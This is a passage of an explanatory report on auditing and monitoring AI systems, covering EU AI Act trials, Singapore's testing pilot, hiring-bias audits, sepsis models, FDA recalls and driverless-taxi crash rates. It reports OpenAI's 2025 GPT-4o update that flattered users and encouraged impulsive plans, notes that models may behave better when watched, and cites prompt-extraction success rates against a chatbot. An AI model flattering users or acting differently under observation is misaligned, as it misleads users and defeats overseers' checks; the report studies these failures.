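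Autischer and colleagues also count the whole rise in confidence as an improvement, which is debatable. A program that is right 68 per cent of the time should be about 68 per cent confident on average. If the 78.7 per cent figure is an average over the same photographs, the new version is overconfident by about ten points, whereas the old one was underconfident. The rise in accuracy is only approximate, because the two versions were tested on different sets of photographs. Software assigned the race and age labels, so its mistakes affect the fairness figures.

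Even so, the trial found a weakness that was not apparent from the documents, and it made the developers collect missing information. They recommend using the catalogue as a guide during development, which seems right.

The trial was not a legal conformity assessment, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and the trial did not produce the quality management system, monitoring plan or declaration that the AI Act requires. A provider of such software may not be allowed to assess it internally, because the Act lists emotion recognition under biometrics and most of the standards that a biometric provider needs for internal control are still missing. Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical and safety purposes.

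The assessors were also the developers. They did not report how many hours the work took, so another company cannot use the trial to estimate its own costs.

### Nearly 500 questions about a hiring program

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its annex on technical documentation into 94 requirements and 488 guiding questions for providers of hiring software. Researchers in Pisa wrote them with software developers and compliance staff from the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They had in mind a program that uses another company's language model to read résumés, score applicants and draw up a shortlist, with a recruiter making the final decision.

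| Question, in simpler words | Evidence the provider could offer |
|---|---|
| Which facts about applicants do you assume predict good work? | The instructions given to the model, and tests that remove one item from a résumé to see whether the score changes |
| What is the score supposed to measure, how does the system calculate it, and can you see every step? | Reasons for the chosen measure, and the supplier's description of its model |
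| Once the system is in use, which patterns in its output would you treat as signs of a risk? | Logs of inputs and outputs, and automatic alerts when a gap between groups passes a set limit |

The question of how the system calculates the score is hard to answer when the model belongs to another company. Under the Act, the model's supplier only has to give the hiring company a high-level description. The AI Office and national authorities get the detailed account of the training and the reasons for design choices. Europe's Code of Practice largely keeps this division. The hiring company can ask for more in its contract, but a large model developer has more bargaining power. The AI Office is supposed to recommend terms for such contracts, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any.

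The question about monitoring is easier because the provider can examine the rankings without seeing inside the model, if it can get the customer's logs. But the questions, like EN 18286, let the provider set the limits, including the accuracy threshold, which it only has to state and justify.

Nobody has yet tried the 488 questions on a working product. The study therefore tests only whether people can turn the law into criteria, and its finding about missing information comes from reading the law rather than observing providers. A real trial would also show how long an audit takes. If each answer took 15 minutes, answering all the questions would take 122 hours, not including time spent running tests.

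### Outside testers in Singapore

Singapore's trial tested products that companies were already using or about to use. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes how this government-owned non-profit paired 17 organisations with 16 testing firms. The applications included an airport chatbot, a tool that summarises hospital reports, an email writer for bank staff and a program for screening job candidates. The testers had to come from outside the organisation and test the whole application, not just its language model. The pilot excluded checks of company procedures. Many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds of hours.

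There was no common set of criteria, so each company chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccuracy was the most common choice, for 15 applications. Breaches of industry rules and harmful content were each chosen for nine, and unfair bias for five.

The most common obstacle was test data. Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating realistic cases, since a standard benchmark cannot show whether a chatbot answers correctly from one company's own documents. Five had technical problems connecting to the application, and five had problems with confidentiality. Four struggled to get enough time from experts, four could not see what happened inside the application between question and answer, and three got results that changed when they repeated a test.

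Changi General Hospital's tool extracts facts from medical reports and recommends when a patient should return for a check. The testers at first compared only the final text with a doctor's version. They then also checked the extracted facts and ran them through the medical guideline's decision tree to see which recommendation should follow from them. Seeing inside the application in this way helped them tell whether a bad recommendation came from misreading the report or misapplying the guideline.

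Assessors also had to define their measures. For example, a "faithfulness" score can count statements that the source supports or statements that the source does not contradict. If a summary says that a patient has no allergies but the source report never mentions allergies, that statement counts as faithful only under the second definition. Two testers could therefore both report "95 per cent faithful" and mean different things. A general completeness score has a similar problem, because it may give the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report no more weight than any other fact.

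Most pairs used a few hundred test cases. Three hundred cases without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is at most about 1 per cent, which might be enough for an internal search tool but seems weak for medical advice. A test of 10,000 independent prompts has only a 63 per cent chance of revealing a fault that occurs 0.01 per cent of the time. One tester claims in the pilot report that about 10,000 prompts can catch such a fault with 99.99 per cent confidence, but that would take about 92,000. A standard that specified the formula for sample size would prevent this kind of mistake.

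The organisers chose not to see the test results, which was probably a reasonable concession to get companies to take part. The pilot therefore shows that outside testing is practical, but it does not show how many applications had serious faults or whether the companies fixed them.

Participants wanted standards that would lead two testers of the same system to the same result. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, has since published voluntary guidance that draws on the pilot, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The pilot also became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Taking part in the Sandbox does not bring regulatory approval. In May 2026, Singapore also announced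 a scheme to accredit testers.

### Two hiring products and two tests for bias

Two of the latest 13 pairs in the Sandbox tested hiring products. Asenion tested SAVOS, a recruitment assistant from impress.ai that scores résumés and interviews candidates by chat. AIDX tested a feature of the job site JobStreet that shows people how well they fit a vacancy.

By their own accounts, Asenion and AIDX looked for bias in different ways. Asenion gave SAVOS invented résumés and calculated impact ratios, which New York's law on hiring tools requires. An impact ratio is one group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. AIDX changed details such as race or gender in an invented candidate's profile and had a language model judge how much JobStreet's answer changed.

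These methods can disagree about the same program. Suppose a program takes two points off every woman's score. Comparing altered profiles would find the penalty each time, but the impact ratio could still be a perfect 1 if the cut-off were low enough for everyone to pass. Another program might give identical résumés identical scores but reward unbroken employment. If fewer women had worked without a break, the impact ratio would show a gap that changing the name or gender would miss. A standard for hiring software should therefore probably require both methods.

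The time required also varied. The SAVOS test took about 220 hours of work across both companies, partly because impress.ai had not designed the product for outside testing. The JobStreet test took 44 working days.

### Letting software do the audit

Automation might reduce these costs. Paul and Nandy ran automated checks based on the AI Act on the advisory chatbot whose changing document collection had raised its error rate. The software found all eight problems that a manual audit had confirmed. One was that the chatbot did not record how much randomness it used for each answer, so if two customers asked the same question and got contradictory advice, there would be no record to explain why. Attackers could extract its hidden instructions in 23 per cent of attempts and obtain prohibited advice in 8 per cent.

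This is encouraging for routine re-checks, but it covers only one system, and matching a list of eight known problems does not reveal any problems that both audits missed.

Free online tools for checking compliance do much less. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 and ran six invented cases, including a résumé-screening program, through the eight that use questionnaires. Ten of the 12 help users determine whether a system is high-risk. Only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, for which a provider needs evidence about its data, tests and logs. One chatbot classed a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk when the user objected. Tao and colleagues consider the tools useful only for early orientation. A hiring company could learn from one that it has duties, but would still have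 to find out how to meet them.

### What assessors agreed to check

Assessors mostly agreed that they should measure accuracy, test both ordinary and difficult inputs, and have experts in the field define a good answer. They had no common rule for how accurate a system must be, how many cases to test or which groups to compare.

The emotion-recognition trial found a large gap in accuracy between age groups but excused it. AIDX left age out of its test of JobStreet, and Asenion's impact ratios covered only race and gender. A provider could therefore follow either hiring test and learn nothing about age discrimination, which is one of the claims in the lawsuit against Workday.

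The trials cannot show how often AI systems would fail an audit, because there are few of them and the companies in Singapore volunteered. A company that expected an embarrassing result had little reason to join. Several assessors also had a stake in the outcome, most obviously Autischer and colleagues, who were certifying software they had built.

None of these trials had two independent auditors assess the same system against the same criteria and compare their conclusions. Two applications in Singapore's pilot had more than one tester, but the two firms at Changi Airport did different jobs. One attacked the chatbot, while the other simulated ordinary and unusual customers. Giving each of the 17 applications a second tester with the same instructions would take roughly 850 to 1,700 hours at the pilot's usual rate. That seems a modest amount of work to learn whether the criteria are precise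 enough for auditors to agree.

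## What observation of systems in use has found

Researchers have studied hospital software and driverless taxis after release, and OpenAI has described a chatbot update that passed its release checks but was withdrawn after three days.

### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

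*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis (67 per cent), although it raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays with an alert.

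Epic and the Michigan team had measured different things. Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and ignored scores that came after a doctor had stepped in. Singh criticised Epic for using a definition that did not help patients, but did not accuse it of a mistake in its analysis. A hiring program tested against past recruiters' choices has the same weakness.

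Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using records of their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time the outside researchers' results were broadly similar.

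| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no early blood count was available | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But a hospital that copied its cut-off score from another could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts. The last row matters because Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. If those patients count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of all cases in Michigan and 54 per cent at Emory, instead of 60 per cent. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one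 patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

The first version also needed local checks. Outside studies of it found AUCs ranging from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

These checks came late. The Michigan result appeared three years after the first version's release, and the first large study of the second version at several health systems appeared about four years after that version's release. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model. A product stays in use after a bad result in a medical journal unless somebody has a duty to act on that result.

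### Recalls and injury reports

The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared 1,357 medical devices that use AI, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. The usual route requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but does not require a trial showing that patients benefit.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices to the FDA's recall records in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for all devices cleared by the same route. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds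 of a recall.

A later study makes that link look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent for those with one. The gap narrowed once they allowed for other differences, such as whether the device included hardware. For a typical device with no safety reports, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 4.9 per cent without a study and 3.7 per cent with one, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. But the adjustment may hide some of the effect, because it also allowed for problems that users had reported, which poor testing could have caused.

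Someone has to decide to recall a device, so the number of recalls partly measures how companies respond to faults. It leaves out faults that nobody notices and faults that a company quietly repairs in a software update. Lee and colleagues found that publicly listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. They suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early. Another explanation is that listed companies sell more units, which gives faults more chances to show up.

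Injury reports are even harder to interpret. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in the FDA's adverse event database to 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood-glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the reports. (The paper also attributes more than 98 per cent of reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four largest product types account for only 82 per cent.) The two products' makers may report more diligently than others or have far more users, so the high counts don't show that the products are dangerous.

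The reports leave out much of what an investigator would need. None gave the location of the event, 32 per cent had no date, and 73 per cent did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional. Two reports described deaths, but the text of neither indicated that the device was responsible. In another case, a heart scan wrongly came back negative and the patient later needed urgent care. The maker filed this as an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

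The database was also designed for devices that break. Suppose a program gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it, because one patient in five would be healthy even if the 80 per cent were accurate. Someone has to compare all 100 predictions with the outcomes to find the error. Babic and colleagues also point out that doctors may ignore a program they find useless, and nobody reports it. They propose that manufacturers report every quarter on changes to the training data and to the conditions in which doctors use the device.

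### Approving an update in advance

A manufacturer that finds a fault has to change its device, which may require a new application to the regulator. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make changes that the regulator has approved beforehand without a new application. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), defines the plan as a document with three parts. A plan for an invented program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays might look like this.

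| Part of the plan | In the X-ray program |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retraining twice a year on images from new makes of scanner |
| Modification protocol | A test on 1,000 patients whose images played no part in training. The new version must find at least 90% of pneumonias, correctly clear 85% of healthy patients, and do no more than 2 points worse in any age group |
| Impact assessment | More false alarms might delay other patients, so the manufacturer checks the alarm rate at small hospitals too |

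If a retrained version finds 93 per cent of pneumonias overall but does four points worse than the old one in patients over 80, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. To sell the program for detecting tuberculosis, the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA. A plan does not permit new uses, learning without supervision or unrestricted replacement of the model, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes.

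Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, has had an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. Its developers kept test patients separate from training patients and had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse than the old one in subgroups.

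The European rule that lets a provider plan for changes in its first assessment is similar, but nobody outside the company approves the tests for a hiring program. The American plan is stricter because the regulator sees the pass marks before the manufacturer knows the results. However, it covers only changes that the manufacturer makes. If the hospital starts to treat older patients, the program stays the same and the plan may not require a test. Monitoring has to detect such changes. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a count by Dolin and colleagues, who found that only about 9 per cent of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for monitoring after release. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after sale.

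### Crashes per million miles

Since 2021 the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, used the reports from 2021 to 2024 to compare Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers.

The raw reports could not be compared directly with reports of human crashes, because until 2025 companies had to report even a scrape on the way into a car park, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged that a person would normally have reported only 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police.

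Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles with nobody driving:

64 crashes / 50 million miles = 1.28 crashes per million miles

TechSpot reports that the figure for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because if the 64 crashes were independent, Waymo's true rate is plausibly between about 1.0 and 1.6. The results varied between cities. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin, where it had driven relatively little.

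The same reports contain 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, counting those with a human supervisor, and 10 for its competitor Zoox. These counts can't be used to compare the two companies' safety, because companies do not have to report their mileage and only Waymo volunteers it. Zoox's 10 crashes would be more than twice the human rate in Waymo's cities if its cars had driven 1 million miles, but about an eighth of that rate if they had driven 20 million, and the public record does not rule out either. Adding mileage to the compulsory report would settle the question, which makes its omission hard to defend.

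How safe a system appears also depends on the drivers it is compared with. According to Waymo's safety page, human drivers have 7.91 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.04 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.88, is 89 per cent below the human rate there but only 57 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix. A standard therefore has to specify which drivers and roads the baseline covers.

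Waymo's later figures cover more than 220 million miles up to March 2026 and show 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to EVwire. IIHS had found 81 per cent fewer in a smaller sample. The agreement between Waymo and an outside organisation is good evidence, though IIHS still relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

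On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version praised almost anything and encouraged users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it after widespread reports from users, which VentureBeat (2025) described.

The update had passed its checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what they were and what each one found.

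| Check before full release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No specific release test for flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |
| Experienced staff talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

OpenAI released the update because the numbers looked good and the staff's doubts were only impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

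The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up ratings as a training signal, which it thinks weakened the signal that had been keeping flattery in check. The training and the trial could therefore both reward flattery. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

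By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day. This was much faster than the three years it took to expose the first sepsis model. Users could see the flattery and post examples publicly, whereas a patient whom the sepsis model fails to flag does not know the model exists.

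OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only people's impressions. This is a good example of how monitoring can improve the next check before release. But the account is the company's own, and it gives no figures for how often the model flattered people before or after the update, so an auditor could not use it to decide how much flattery is too much.

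### Studying conversations without exposing users

To measure such a fault in use, somebody has to examine real conversations, which may include medical worries or confessions. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to limit the intrusion. A company can publish only summaries of many conversations, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio, or it can keep the monitoring in-house and add other safeguards.

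Summaries lose detail. For example, a tool that reported only topics appearing in at least 1,000 conversations would protect the privacy of a person with an unusual problem, but it would also hide a fault that affects 40 people with a rare illness. A lower threshold would reveal more faults but expose more about individuals. Clio's makers call this a trade-off between privacy and "granularity", or level of detail, according to Rao and colleagues. Clio also cannot establish what users intended, and its findings about one company's chatbot may not apply to another's.

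Removing names from logs does not always protect users' privacy, because the times and details of an AI agent's activities could help an outsider work out who was using it. Software that looks for personal details can also miss sensitive material, such as sexual stories that users have written with a chatbot. And a provider may have promised its business customers that nobody else will see their logs, so it could have a good reason to refuse an outside auditor's legitimate request for them.

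A more practical standard would have the provider run an agreed measurement on its own logs and let an auditor check the method and a small sample. The flattery measurement could report the share of conversations in which the model endorsed a plainly bad plan, without any transcript leaving the company. Auditors would still need a way to confirm that the provider had run the measurement on all the logs.

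### What each monitoring signal misses

A provider can watch several signals once its system is in use. The table applies the main ones to the supermarket's hiring program.

| Signal | What the provider watches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input drift | Whether résumés still resemble those used in training | A change in what makes a good worker, if the résumés look the same |
| Output drift | Whether scores or shortlists change | Bias that was there from the start and stays constant |
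| Delayed outcomes | Whether the people hired stay for a year | Anything about rejected applicants, and any fault until a year has passed |
| Complaints | What applicants and recruiters report | Faults that people cannot see, or do not know how to report |
| Sampled human review | Recruiters' opinions of randomly chosen rankings | Rare faults, and mistakes that the recruiters would also make |

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of change behind the first row. In covariate shift, the inputs change, as when many more school-leavers apply. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and results changes. If the warehouse installs robots, a forklift licence may stop predicting who does well, even though the same people apply with the same résumés. A measure of drift in the data, like the index in ETSI's sales-forecasting example, would detect covariate shift but not concept drift.

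*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, a study of software that American veterans' hospitals use nationwide, found only minor drift in performance between 2016 and 2019. It warns that hospitals with more varied patients or faster-changing practices might see more. *TRIAGE* points out that the provider also has to watch each signal separately for each group.

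Outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they are often late, expensive to collect or never available. Complaints come sooner but are biased. One expert told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The flattery case suggests the opposite problem with ratings, since users can give high ratings to a fault that pleases them.

Human review avoids both biases if the reviewers choose cases at random, but it needs large samples. If a fault affects one ranking in 1,000, a recruiter who reviews 200 rankings has an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. A provider could review a random sample every month and add cases flagged by the other signals. It would have to report the two sets separately, because including the flagged cases would inflate the error rate.

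Official guidance gives little help in choosing among these signals. American and European regulators encourage monitoring but do not specify how to detect a decline in performance, according to *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*. The NIST report by Rao and colleagues is the fullest official account of the difficulties. They held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

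Many of the complaints were practical. A product may run on the computers of several companies, each of which keeps part of the logs. Employees use chatbots through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it has trouble finding out what others do with them. Monitoring costs money, and customers may not want to pay for it. Some models may also behave better when watched, in use as well as in tests.

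Participants also said it was unclear what an organisation should do after finding an anomaly. This seems the easiest of these gaps for a standard to fill. The standard could require the provider to name, before the sale, the person who investigates each kind of alarm and to specify which findings require that person to suspend the system. The workshops collected opinions, so they show what practitioners find difficult but not how often monitoring fails.

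### What incident databases record

Several organisations collect public reports of harm from AI. Rao and colleagues list the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each uses its own criteria, and experts disagree on what counts as an "AI incident". One workshop participant complained that which incidents are recorded depends heavily on news coverage. A strange answer from a famous chatbot is more likely to reach the press than a faulty ranking of job applicants at a warehouse.

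Companies have weak incentives to report their own incidents, and much of the relevant information is confidential. Anthropic did disclose four of the break-ins during tests in 2026, but a database that relies on voluntary disclosure makes open companies look worse than secretive ones. Legal duties to report serious incidents should help, at least with those the provider knows about.

Some harms can't be detected from any single case. Suppose the hiring program lowers older applicants' chance of an interview from 20 to 18 per cent. Among 10,000 older applicants, 200 lose an interview. None of those 200 can tell that the program made the difference, because most older applicants would have been turned down anyway. No one complains and no journalist writes a story, so the database has no record of the harm.

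Like the crash reports, the databases don't record how much the systems are used. If the number of reported chatbot incidents doubled in a year while the number of conversations tripled, the rate per conversation would have fallen by a third. Reports could also double because more journalists were covering the subject. Auditors can use the databases to find kinds of failure they should test for, but not to rank products by safety.

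### What would have happened without the system

Even complete records of a system in use can't show what would have happened without it. This makes medical alarms hard to evaluate, because a good alarm prevents the outcome it predicts. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) shows that the more harm a model prevents, the less accurate it appears.

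Suppose a model flags 100 patients, and 60 of them would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent deterioration in 40 of those 60. The records then show that only 20 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, so the alerts seem to be right 20 per cent of the time instead of 60. A hospital might therefore switch the model off and lose the benefit.

Ansari and colleagues correct the figure by estimating how many bad outcomes the model prevented:

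true share of correct alerts = observed share + (outcomes prevented / all patients) / (alerts / all patients)

Here that gives 0.20 + (0.04 / 0.10), or 60 per cent. In simulations, the correction produced figures close to the true ones. But the hospital must know how well the treatment works and must have recorded everything that influences both who gets treated and who recovers. Nobody can fully verify from the records that nothing relevant is missing. The method also applies only to models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

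The sepsis studies could also have the opposite bias. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which is reassuring, but they did not study whether that version saved lives.

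Hospitals could measure the effect of alerts by withholding them from randomly chosen patients. This is the most reliable method, but also the hardest to justify once doctors depend on the alerts. For driverless taxis, human drivers in the same cities are a reasonable comparison group, although some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed at home if the driverless taxis weren't available.

A random comparison would be easier to defend in hiring. The supermarket could interview a small share of applicants chosen at random, say 100 out of 2,000, without telling the interviewers which ones they were. If the low-ranked applicants interviewed as well as the others, the program would be adding little. The supermarket would still have to hire some of them to learn how they performed in the warehouse.

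## How audit duties already in force have worked

Hiring software, large online platforms, medical devices and computer-security products already undergo outside checks, and the last two have done so for decades. In all four cases, the company being checked normally pays the assessor.

| Regime | What somebody must check | Criteria | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Automated hiring tools, for bias by sex and race, every year | A fixed formula with no pass mark | The employer or the tool's vendor |
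| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, every year | The wording of the law | The platform |
| EU medical-device law | Higher-risk devices and their makers, before sale and periodically afterwards | Safety and performance requirements, with harmonised standards | The manufacturer |
| Common Criteria | Security products, mostly when governments or other large buyers demand it | A profile for the type of product, or claims that the maker writes | The maker |

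### New York's formula

Since July 2023, New York employers have been allowed to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor has to calculate impact ratios. If a program selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the selection rates are 30 and 50 per cent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The US federal agencies that enforce employment-discrimination law generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact (the "four-fifths rule"), so a result of 0.60 could lead to an investigation. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes 0.60 can keep using the program without breaking that law.

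If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if 15 of the 20 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 20, the same ratio for interviews is 0.33.

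Small groups cause a different problem. In a worked example in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a program selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90, so the figure is unreliable. It is the example's only ratio below 0.80, and the auditor could legally omit it because the group makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary would still have to give the group's numbers and the reason for the omission.

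### Why a missing audit need not be a breach

A few months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 employers (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 13 (3 per cent) had posted a notice to applicants.

Not all of that 95 per cent necessarily broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have sent their notices by email or posted the audit where the students did not find it. Employers also decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the program's score 60 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent therefore needs an audit, but one that uses the same program and weights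 the two equally may not.

An employer could also have commissioned an audit, disliked the result and kept it private, risking a fine to avoid a discrimination lawsuit. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a lawsuit can cost far more. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law.

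A standard could reduce the problem by requiring every employer above a certain size to file a short declaration. An employer that uses no such tool would say so, and one that claims an exemption would explain why. An authority could then check a sample of the exemptions.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 audits in 44 reports. The city keeps no central register, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

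At least one impact ratio was below 0.80 in 53 per cent of the audits. This finding and the earlier study's, that 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.80, can both be true because each report contains many ratios. The earlier study had 386 ratios from 13 reports, so the other 4 per cent comes to about 15 low ratios, or slightly more than one per report on average. The published results may look better than those of employers in general, since employers with bad results had the most reason not to publish.

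Auditors applied the formula differently, although it is a single division. The rule requires them to divide by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. In 54 per cent of audits at least one ratio did, usually because the auditor had divided by a different group's rate. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, which the rule allows when there are too few records. Some of these audits generated the applicants' scores at random, so a reader can learn nothing about the hiring tool from them.

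Missing information about applicants was the most serious problem. In 83 per cent of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing information belonged to one group:

lowest possible rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

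In the city's worked example, the program selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, and their impact ratio is 0.84. It also assesses 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if none of them were selected and 1.27 if all of them were. By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. An AI standard should therefore set a limit on missing demographic data, above which the auditor must decline to give a conclusion.

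### How pooling hides a biased job

The law lets auditors combine records from several jobs and employers. This gives them larger samples, but it can hide bias in a particular job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of three jobs. A vendor's program selects 50 men and 50 women for each of the first two jobs, but 50 men and 30 women for the third. Across all three jobs, it selects 150 men and 130 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.60 for the third job but 0.87 for the three jobs combined.

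Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found this pattern in real records. They obtained about 4 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, screened between 2018 and 2022 by one vendor, pymetrics, which assesses applicants with online games. Across all applications, pymetrics's software recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But among positions with enough data, 10.6 per cent had a statistically significant ratio below 0.80 for Black applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to these positions.

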